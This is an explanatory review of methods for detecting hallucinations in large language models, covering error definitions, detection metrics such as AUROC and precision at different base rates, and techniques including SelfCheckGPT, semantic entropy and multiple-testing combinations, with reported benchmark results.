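# Anomaly detection, adversarial training and interpretability as ways of catching AI errors, and their costs and limits

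## What counts as an AI error and how detection is measured

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers usually have the same grammar, tone and level of detail as its right ones. Fluent text that is false, or that the supplied source does not support, is commonly called hallucination. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) traces the term to machine translation, where it described a translation that read well in the target language but did not reflect the source sentence. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) points out that older language models' errors often came out as nonsense, which made them easier to notice.

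In a typical case from September 2025, described in Futurism's *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say*, a user asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the gross domestic product of various countries. The model gave more than two trillion dollars for Poland, while the International Monetary Fund's figure was about 979 billion. The user checked only because some of the numbers looked too high, and wondered how many less obvious errors they had missed.

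Three families of techniques aim to catch such errors automatically. Anomaly detection looks for unusual answers or unusual activity inside the network. Adversarial training uses examples that a system currently gets wrong. Interpretability looks for signs of error in the network's own computation. Critics commonly say that these methods need too much computing, scale poorly and depend on expert knowledge. Judging those criticisms requires a definition of error and a way to score a detector.

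### Factual errors, faithfulness errors and confabulations

A factual error is a false statement about the world. A faithfulness error is a statement that contradicts the document supplied to the model, or that a reader cannot verify from it. One answer can be both, as in Brunello's example, where the document gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 feet) and the answer gives it as 1,083 metres.

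A confabulation is a wrong, arbitrary answer that changes when someone asks the question again. Brunello treats confabulations as a subset of hallucinations and credits Farquhar and colleagues (2024) with a method that detects them by generating several answers to one question and measuring how much they vary.

An older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, is used inconsistently. For Alansari and Luqman, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something that the source does not contain. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language and Foundation Models* (2025) uses "intrinsic" for text that contradicts itself, and cites a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues for this. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the same survey for using "intrinsic" to mean text that contradicts the source. So two detectors described as finding intrinsic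 hallucinations may detect different kinds of error.

Li and colleagues also define hallucination formally. If F(q) is the set of acceptable answers to a question q, a response r is a hallucination when it is not in F(q). They concede that this definition compares strings, so it counts a correct answer as an error if its wording is not in F(q). In practice, somebody has to decide when two answers mean the same thing, and every figure for a detector's performance depends on that decision. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) argues that a detector is hard even to design without a rigorous definition, and that researchers should target specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination.

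Four cases put the definitions under some strain.

A model may repeat a widely believed falsehood because versions of it are common in its training data. Brunello's example is the claim that people use about 20 percent of their brains. This is a factual error but probably not a confabulation, since the model will tend to give the same answer each time. Methods that compare repeated answers miss such consistent errors. If the user supplied an article containing the myth and asked for a summary, repeating it would be faithful. Brunello defines world knowledge as what people commonly consider true, which, read literally, would make the myth a fact. "False of the world" therefore has to mean false on the best evidence, which gives whoever writes the answer key a lot of power over what counts as an error.

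A true statement can also be missing from the source. Alansari and Luqman give a hypothetical example in which a model is asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The model names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date that isn't in the reference text but may well be accurate. The date is a faithfulness error but, if accurate, not a factual one. Whether it should be flagged depends on the task. An unsupported detail is a defect in a summary of a patient's notes, even if it is true, but is acceptable in a chat about novels.

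An outdated fact was true when the developers collected the training data but is false when the user asks, so whether it is a factual error depends on the date. Nothing the model learned before the change could show that the fact is out of date. A detector that relies on the model alone therefore has little evidence to use, and checking the fact against a source with a known date seems to be the only sure remedy. Retrieval does not remove the problem entirely. Brunello describes a model that receives a series of news articles in which a later one updates an earlier one. If the model repeats the earlier article, its answer is faithful to that article but factually wrong.

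The hardest case is a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. Someone who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct result by an invalid step. Li and colleagues call the equivalent in a language model a procedural hallucination. Every statement in the response is true, but the model got there through flawed reasoning or without proper grounds in its training data. Their formula, however, leaves out the reasoning. It requires that no single training example support the statement, so a valid inference that combines two examples would count as a hallucination. On the definitions used here, the final answer is not a factual error, but the rule about crossing out sixes is one if the model states it. A benchmark that grades only final answers labels the response correct, so a detector that flags the faulty working is marked as raising a false alarm.

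### Detecting an error, correcting it and preventing it

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) classifies work as detection if it identifies a hallucination after it occurs, as mitigation if it improves or trims an existing output, and as prevention if it changes the data or training so that fewer hallucinations arise. A piece of work can have more than one label.

Engineers can use adversarial training to prevent errors or to improve detection, and the two uses call for different evidence. Training the answering model on questions it gets wrong prevents errors but does not detect them in new answers, while training a separate detector on errors it currently misses improves detection. A lower error rate supports the claim that training prevented errors, but only a test on outputs with known labels can show that a detector works.

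### Why errors persist, and how common they are

A language model first learns by predicting the next token of existing text, and it always produces some continuation, whether or not its training data settled the question. Brunello adds that the data contain a lot about popular topics and little about obscure ones. This explains why a model has gaps in its knowledge, but not why later training fails to teach it to admit them.

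In September 2025, Adam Kalai and co-authors at OpenAI argued that hallucinations persist partly because tests reward guessing. In a post of 5 September, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but are part of the reason they persist. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so the model should always guess to maximize its score. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, a guess would earn p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, and the model should guess only when p exceeded one half. Tests are usually scored the first way, so developers who tune their models to score well on them are also tuning them to guess.

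Recent models make fewer errors, at least on their makers' tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for computer tasks, in October 2026, and its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises a significant step up in factuality. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives results from an internal benchmark of prompts that induce errors. At low reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was wrong 53.6% of the time and GPT-6.1 Terra 16.7%. At maximum effort, where the model does much more computing before it answers, GPT-6.1 Terra was wrong 4.3% of the time, 18 percentage points less than its predecessor. InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that the result is specific to the benchmark and may differ in everyday conversation. Outsiders also cannot easily rerun the benchmark, because it belongs to OpenAI.

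Error rates from different tests are barely comparable. In May 2025, PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* reported results for two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%. On SimpleQA, which has more general questions, the rates were 51% and 79%. A few months later, TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* reported on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which gives models short documents to summarise and counts the summaries that contain information not found in the original. On that test, the rate was about 0.8% for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, and 4.9% for GPT-5 mini. PersonQA and SimpleQA measure factual errors in answers given mostly from memory. Vectara's test measures faithfulness errors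 when the model has the document in front of it, so it would count the 1797 date as an error. These models are now old, and the gap between the kinds of test matters more than the individual figures.

### Text, token probabilities and activations

A detector's capabilities depend on what its builder can access. At each step, the network turns the text so far into activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute. It uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule then picks one. A builder can therefore have one of three levels of access: the text alone, the text and the probabilities, or both of these and the activations.

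Anyone who uses a chatbot has the text of its answers. A detector can work from this text alone, by comparing an answer with a reference work or by asking the same question ten times and comparing the replies. Token probabilities are available only if the provider releases them or the user runs the model. They measure how expected each word was, which is only loosely related to truth, since a model can give a popular myth a high probability and a correct but rare surname a low one. Reading activations requires running the network on one's own machines, so outsiders can do it for models whose weights are public, but only the developer can do it for closed models. Whoever has the activations can also compute the probabilities and read the text. A hospital that buys access to a model through a web interface cannot use a method that needs activations, however well the method works.

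### Scores, thresholds and the base rate

A detector scores each output for how likely it is to be wrong and flags every output that scores above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong.

Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three right answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags both wrong answers and one right one, so recall is 100%, the false positive rate is 33% and precision is 67%. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags only the answer that scored 0.9, so precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 50%. The AUROC is useful because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random wrong output scores higher than a random correct one. Here the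 wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score right answers higher than wrong ones, and reversing the sign of its scores would bring the AUROC above 0.5.

AUROC leaves out how many outputs are wrong to begin with, and in deployment this matters a great deal. Take 1,000 answers of which 50 are wrong, and a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. It flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers. It also flags 95 of the 950 right ones. Of 135 flags, 40 are justified, and precision is about 30%. In general, with base rate b (the share of outputs that are wrong), recall R and false positive rate F:

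precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The detector correctly classifies 40 wrong and 855 right answers, for an accuracy of 89.5%, while a detector that never flags anything scores 95%. The flags are still useful, because a reviewer who reads the 135 flagged answers finds four fifths of the errors. Only 10 of the 865 unflagged answers are wrong, an error rate of about 1.2%, compared with 5% across all answers. Whether 95 false alarms are acceptable depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm a missed error does. Raising precision to 80% at the same recall would require cutting the false positive rate to about 1%.

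Real base rates vary widely. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, tested compact models on several question sets. The models were wrong on 93% of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, 74% of the open questions in Natural Questions, and 2.5% of ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice set. The table shows how the same imaginary detector (80% recall, 10% false positives) would perform on 1,000 answers at these rates and at some of the rates given earlier.

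| Setting | Share wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, summaries (TechRepublic) | 0.8% | 6 | 99 | 6% |
| Compact models, ARC-Challenge (*HalluScan*) | 2.5% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, maximum effort (Help Net Security) | 4.3% | 34 | 96 | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, low effort (Help Net Security) | 16.7% | 134 | 83 | 62% |
| Compact models, Natural Questions (*HalluScan*) | 74% | 592 | 26 | 96% |
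| Compact models, TruthfulQA (*HalluScan*) | 93% | 744 | 7 | 99% |

So as models improve, a larger share of the alarms from a detector of fixed quality are false. The calculation assumes the same recall and false positive rate in every row, which is optimistic if the errors that remain in a better model are also harder to detect.

The imaginary detector is also more accurate than the average detector in *HalluScan*. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, 80% recall at a 10% false positive rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. *HalluScan* reports average AUROCs, across all its methods and models, of 0.660 on ARC-Challenge, 0.600 on TruthfulQA and 0.545 on Natural Questions. On the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.66 and a 10% false positive rate has a recall of about 24%. In the example with 50 wrong answers, it would catch 12 and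 still raise 95 false alarms. The best methods do better than these averages. The ARC-Challenge figure is also based on few errors, since a 2.5% error rate yields only 25 in 1,000 questions.

A high AUROC on the dataset used to train or tune a detector may reflect quirks of that dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* recommends evaluating detectors on a different dataset and comparing them with both naive classifiers that use features of the training set and simple linear probes (small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as correctness, from activations). In September 2025, its authors knew of no detection method based purely on activations that had been evaluated this way.

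### Three families of methods, and their rivals

Anomaly detection measures how unusual an output is by scoring its distance from a reference distribution, a collection of normal cases. It can compare text, probabilities or activations. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) is an early example that uses activations. Its method required no training or prior exposure to false statements, and performed about as well as a supervised baseline. The method can establish that an anomaly is present but not that none is, so an output it doesn't flag may still be false. Anomaly detection in general is also limited as a way to find errors because being unusual is different from being wrong.

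Adversarial training succeeds if the system handles its hardest cases correctly. Engineers find or write inputs on which the current system fails, add them to the training set, retrain the system and repeat. For hallucination, the hard cases are typically plausible falsehoods placed alongside well-grounded statements.

Interpretability methods examine a model's internal computation. The simplest tool is the probe, which looks for a pattern in the network's activations that was associated with errors in earlier examples. A well-known early probe by Azaria and Mitchell (2023) distinguished true from false statements with 71 to 83% accuracy. Probes are similar to anomaly detectors, which may read the same activations but measure how far they lie from normal cases. More ambitious interpretability work tries to identify the parts of the network that produce an error.

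The three families have to improve on two other ways of catching errors. Retrieval-based checking fetches documents from a trusted source and compares the answer with them. Brunello rates it as potentially very accurate, within the limits of the sources available. The other option is to have a second model judge the answer. In one version, which Brunello credits to Cohen and colleagues (2023), an examiner model asks the first model a series of questions to expose inconsistencies. Both alternatives also take computing power, which should be counted when comparing them with a probe or a sampling method.

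### The three complaints

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language and Foundation Models*, an April 2025 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, says that self-consistency methods, which generate several answers and compare them, are impractical for real-time uses such as chatbots because they need multiple forward passes (runs of the network over its input). It says adversarial training takes a lot of computation, depends on large annotated datasets, and is hard to scale because the adversarial examples require a lot of human work. It calls expert checking the most reliable method in specialised fields, but also expensive, slow and unscalable.

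The preprint is weak evidence for any of this. It gives no figures for the resources adversarial training requires, and its references do not always match its text. For example, when describing a detection method for vision-language models, it cites a paper about wrong quantities in text summaries. But similar claims appear in more careful surveys. Brunello writes that uncertainty estimation can require substantial resources, especially for larger models, and that classifiers need large, high-quality sets of labelled errors, which are scarce in specialised domains. Alansari and Luqman also report that detectors that learn from examples depend on annotated data. They add that detectors that use numerical representations to compare the meaning of texts can do worse on unfamiliar domains and on languages with little training data.

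Read closely, the complaints have different targets. The one about forward passes concerns repeated sampling, which is only one kind of anomaly detection. The labour of writing hard examples is a problem for adversarial training. The remark about experts concerns people who check answers by hand, which none of the three families strictly requires once a detector is running. Stated so that evidence could refute them for each family, the claims are these:

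- Computing cost: the method needs so much computation, relative to producing the answer in the first place, that routine use is impractical.
- Scalability: a method that works on a small model, short answers and a familiar dataset fails, or becomes unaffordable, on larger models, longer answers and new tasks.
- Expert knowledge: nobody can build or run the method without specialists who supply labels, write the hard cases or interpret the results.

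## Improbable and inconsistent answers as anomalies

Whether a sentence is an anomaly depends on the reference distribution, meaning the texts it is compared with. The claim that the Sun orbits the Earth is common in histories of astronomy, but it would be a strange reply to a question about the Solar System.

A detector without access to the model's activations can still judge an answer by the probabilities the model gave its tokens while writing it, or by comparing it with further answers from the same model to the same question. According to *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, detectors that use entropy and likelihood assume that hallucinated content deviates statistically from the training data or the supplied context. This assumption is true for some errors but badly wrong for others.

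### Token probabilities, perplexity and entropy

Token probabilities could help to detect a language model's errors, and *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two examples to explain why. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably give "footballer" a high probability, since Messi appears often in its training data. After "John Smith is a", it may spread the probability over many professions, and the one it picks will often be wrong.

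For a sentence of J tokens, where p_j is the probability that the model gave the j-th token:

average surprisal = −(1/J) Σ ln p_j

perplexity = exp(average surprisal)

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options for each token. If a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, its average surprisal is about 0.65 and its perplexity is about 1.92.

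Perplexity depends only on the tokens that appear in the text. Entropy also takes the alternatives into account. At position j, it is

H_j = −Σ p_j(w) ln p_j(w)

where w runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability. When two tokens have half each, it is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

Averaging over a long sentence can hide a single bad token. Suppose 19 tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and one, say the year of someone's birth, has a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is 1.24, compared with 1.11 if all 20 had a probability of 0.9. It can therefore be better to score a sentence by its least probable token than by the average.

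A true answer can also be improbable because it is long or because it can be worded in several ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all give the same answer. If a model has a 90% chance of giving that answer, divided evenly among the three wordings, each wording has a probability of 30%. Longer answers are less probable because each extra token multiplies the probability of the whole text by a number below one. Averaging over tokens removes much of this effect, though Farquhar and colleagues concede that the practice has little theoretical justification.

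### SelfCheckGPT

When Manakul, Liusie and Gales wrote their paper, ChatGPT's users could not see its token probabilities, so SelfCheckGPT uses only the text the model produces. The model first answers a prompt at temperature 0, then writes 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1. (Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is.) The detector compares each sentence of the original answer with each of the 20 samples and averages the results.

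SelfCheckGPT tests five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples. The most accurate asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and averages the results. A sentence that gets "no" for 15 of the 20 samples and "yes" for the other five scores 0.75. Another method uses a smaller model trained to recognise when one text contradicts another. The method that needs the least computation only counts words, and gives a sentence a high score if it contains a word that is rare across the samples. Of the remaining two, one measures the similarity between sentences, and the other checks whether multiple-choice questions about the original answer get the same replies from each sample.

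For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people. Annotators judged 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences entirely wrong, 33.1% partly wrong and 27.0% accurate. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random guessing would score about the same as the percentage of wrong sentences. The right-hand column shows results for a harder task, finding the entirely wrong sentences in articles that are not complete fabrications.

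| Method | All wrong sentences | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| Token probabilities from another model, LLaMA-30B (average) | 75.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (average) | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (least probable token) | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word counts | 85.6 | 41.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction model | 92.5 | 45.2 |
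| SelfCheckGPT, language model as judge | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Language model as judge, with a Wikipedia paragraph in place of the samples | 93.6 | 65.3 |

LLaMA's average token probabilities are barely better than guessing at detecting false sentences in GPT-3's text. Manakul and colleagues attribute this to differences in how models phrase things, so that LLaMA could assign low probabilities even to common words in GPT-3's text. Token probabilities taken from a different model therefore mostly measure style.

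The last two rows show that GPT-3's other answers were about as useful as a real reference text on the easier task, but the reference text was clearly better on the harder one, where the errors appear among accurate sentences.

These results are now of historical interest. GPT-3 was wrong in almost three quarters of its sentences, which makes high precision easy to reach, and the articles covered a narrow range of subjects. A single sentence can also contain both true and false claims, and a score for the whole sentence cannot separate them.

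### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between the meanings of several answers. In a June 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1. A language model then grouped the answers, putting two together if each entailed the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore match as replies to a question about the capital of France. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if it finds no match.

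The last step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. If P(C_i) is the resulting probability of group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C_i) ln P(C_i)

When token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version uses the share of answers in each group instead. In tests, it performed about as well.

One of their examples is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. The right answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered KRAS G12D. Suppose that of ten answers, six name G12C, three name G12D and one names something else. The discrete semantic entropy is

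−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, whether they were right or wrong. Because the formula doesn't take correctness into account, the entropy would still be 0.90 if the six answers had named G12D and the three G12C. The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, and a high value is a sign that the model's answers to that question are unstable.

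The experiments covered six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five datasets, including trivia, biomedical questions and simple mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to a recall of about 44% at a false positive rate of 10%. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, such a detector would catch 22 of them and raise 95 false alarms.

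Checking a whole paragraph for inconsistency takes extra steps, because two accurate biographies of one person may cover different facts. In a test on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, a model split each biography into claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the detector averaged the entropy over all the questions about a claim. On the 150 claims, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

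Semantic entropy has a smaller lead in tests on newer models, and sometimes none. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, using the prediction-rejection ratio. This ratio measures how much accuracy improves when a system discards its most uncertain answers, with 0 for discarding at random and 1 for perfect discarding. On questions with a single right answer, semantic entropy averaged 0.589 across the models. The plain probability of the answer, which needs no extra samples, averaged 0.580, and the mean entropy of its tokens averaged 0.593. Asking the model to state its confidence averaged 0.611, but scores ranged from 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.855 for GPT-4.1.

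Other comparisons favour grouping by meaning. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for its extension of semantic entropy on the trivia set TriviaQA, against 0.65 for token entropy. The researchers were testing their own method and chose to highlight this result, so it deserves less weight than an evaluation of many methods. Together, the two papers suggest that the benefit of grouping depends heavily on the model, the questions and the baseline. Goloburda and co-authors also left out reasoning models, which do long intermediate computations before they answer and now handle much of the difficult work.

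### Combining several scores in one test

A developer with several imperfect scores could flag an answer whenever any score is high. With four scores, each with a 10% false positive rate, this could flag up to 40% of correct answers. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, borrow a solution from out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike those a classifier was trained on.

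Their reference distribution consists of calibration prompts that the model answers correctly. For each new prompt, the null hypothesis is that it belongs with them. The method computes a p-value for every score:

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration prompts)

If 29 of 999 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. The procedure then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. For four scores and a target false positive rate of 10%, the thresholds are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, ignoring a small safety margin. Suppose the p-values are 0.030, 0.034, 0.035 and 0.200. The smallest is above 0.012, so no score is extreme enough on its own. But the third, 0.035, is below 0.036, so the procedure flags the prompt for having three moderately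 unusual scores at once.

Given a large enough calibration set, the false positive rate stays below the target with high probability. Recall has no such guarantee, because nobody knows in advance how the scores of wrong answers are distributed. The false positive guarantee also requires that correctly answered prompts in use resemble those in the calibration set. In the experiments, the usual calibration set of 1,000 prompts was too small for a strong guarantee, and the researchers adjusted the thresholds empirically to reach a 10% false positive rate.

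One study combined semantic entropy with three other measures of how much 20 sampled answers differ, and tested the combination on four models with about 7 to 16 billion parameters. At a 10% false positive rate, recall was between 57% and 71% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and between 82% and 91% on TriviaQA. The combination mainly protects against a bad choice of score. On TriviaQA with LLaMA-2-13B, a measure of overlap in wording caught only 30% of the bad prompts, while the combination caught 86%. On CoQA, however, the best single score beat the combination for every model, by up to 4.4 percentage points.

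The labelling method probably inflates all of these figures. A prompt counted as correct only if at least 18 of its 20 sampled answers overlapped sufficiently with the reference answer. A prompt with widely varying answers could therefore hardly count as correct, which favours scores that measure variation. Farquhar and co-authors instead graded one low-temperature answer per question, which is closer to what a user sees.

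Combining the scores also fails to catch wrong answers that the model repeats consistently. A prompt that yields 20 identical wrong answers gets the lowest possible value on every score. All the calibration prompts score at least as high, so every p-value is 1 and the method cannot flag the prompt at any setting.

### Why inconsistency might indicate error

The case for comparing answers has three premises:

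- Errors vary. If training did not settle a question, the model's wrong answers differ from one sample to the next.
- Truths repeat. If training did settle it, the samples agree in meaning.
- Sampling shows the difference. Ten or twenty answers, grouped correctly, are enough to tell the two situations apart.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives the usual explanation for the variation, that models answer even unsettled questions and the content of those answers depends on chance.

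Part of the argument can be proved for questions with exactly one right answer. In the sotorasib example, no group holds more than 60% of the probability, so the right answer cannot have more than 60%. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *The Illusion of Certainty*, that high entropy forces a model's error to be high. They measure error by −ln p(y*), where p(y*) is the probability the model gives to the right answer. In the example, the error must be at least −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Low entropy, however, makes a low error likely only if the model's average error is low, because a model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer.

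Comparing sampled answers can fail in fairly mundane ways. A model that gives one wrong answer 95% of the time will give it ten times in a row in about 60% of cases, so ten samples often miss a mild instability. Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When Farquhar and co-authors asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The algorithm treated these as different meanings and reported a confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", where the first answer implies the second but not the reverse.

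Longer answers make grouping harder still. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between answer length and the number of groups for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions from the SQuAD dataset. When each of ten samples is in its own group, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 whatever the question, so it carries no information. Better grouping could fix much of this, but it would not help with errors that are the same in every sample.

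### Confident, consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a model's wrong default answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all match its meaning. They counted such errors in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

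Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This difference is partly true by definition, because the researchers selected the self-consistent errors for having no variation. The selection also explains the values below 0.5, since correct answers sometimes vary. Token probabilities are a more informative test because they were not used to select the errors. Their AUROC was only 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 on inconsistent ones. A wrong answer that a model repeats every time tends to have a high probability, so using token probabilities instead of semantic entropy does not help much.

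The trend with size lowers recall because self-consistent errors make up a larger share of the total. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors and a larger one makes 50, and 20 of each model's errors are self-consistent. A detector that catches 80% of the inconsistent errors and none of the self-consistent ones catches 64 of the small model's 100 errors but 24 of the larger model's 50, so its recall falls from 64% to 48%.

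*Semantic Energy* (2025) examines questions on which all of a model's sampled answers agree. In some datasets, the agreed answer was wrong for nearly half of these questions, so agreement there was a poor sign that an answer was correct.

Consistent errors can come from falsehoods in the training data, but a model can also be confidently wrong about questions it can otherwise answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly and placed them in new settings, either a request from a child with a school project or a slightly misspelled story about two students called Alice and Bob. Some answers became wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these new errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, whether certainty was measured by token probability, the gap between the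 two most probable tokens or semantic entropy. These percentages cover only errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, so they don't give the share of all errors that are confident.

The confident errors were not just noise either. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the sets of confident errors from the two settings overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. These cases also count against the idea that true answers repeat. The model consistently gives a true answer in one context but confidently gives a false one in another, and resampling the second prompt will not recover the true answer.

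The position paper *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues from such results that most current methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct. This accurately describes the formula for semantic entropy.

Farquhar and co-authors had already acknowledged this limit in 2024. They claim to detect only confabulations, not consistent errors learned from bad data, systematic failures of reasoning or deliberate deception, which they think have different causes and need separate treatment. Because they scored the method on detecting all wrong answers, they regard its AUROC of 0.79 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations alone. They also suggest extending it by rephrasing the question, which could expose some of the errors that Simhi and co-authors found, though not those that recur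 in every setting.

This is a fair reply to the charge that the method fails at its task, but how useful the method is for catching wrong answers of any kind depends on what share of them are confabulations. Farquhar and co-authors argued that the share was large, because semantic entropy outperformed a supervised method that could in principle detect other errors too. However, their evidence comes from LLaMA 2 and its contemporaries, and the results of Tan and colleagues suggest that the share falls as models grow.

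*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* provides some evidence in the opposite direction. It examined Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16 to 47% of hallucinations by the instruction-tuned versions, the model had already given substantial probability to the correct answer, and the percentage rose with model size. Repeated sampling should expose errors like these. If the correct answer has a probability of 30%, ten samples at temperature 1 will include it at least once about 97% of the time. Larger models may therefore make more errors that sampling can expose as well as more that it can't, and the balance probably has to be measured for each model.

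Another option is to compare a model's answer with a different model's. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, so this comparison could reveal many errors that repeatedly sampling one model would miss. The low overlap also suggests that only a minority of these errors come from widely shared myths, although the larger model may have learned more of the answers.

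### Questions with many right answers

Sometimes a model's answers should vary because a question has several correct answers. Goloburda and colleagues use the request "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that knows both names and gives each with equal probability has a semantic entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, even though all its answers are correct. With N equally likely correct answers, the entropy is ln N. A request to name an animal that lives in the desert could therefore easily have higher entropy than the sotorasib question, on which four answers in ten were wrong.

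The researchers rewrote 539 questions in three forms: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. From the first form to the second, the prediction-rejection ratio fell from 0.589 to 0.429 for semantic entropy and from 0.556 to 0.372 for perplexity. It fell most, from 0.611 to 0.262, when the models were asked to state their confidence.

Vague questions caused the opposite failure. The models almost never asked what the user meant and tended to pick one interpretation and answer it confidently, so the scores looked more reassuring than they should have. A detector could therefore flag a harmless list of desert animals but miss a confident answer based on a misinterpretation of the question.

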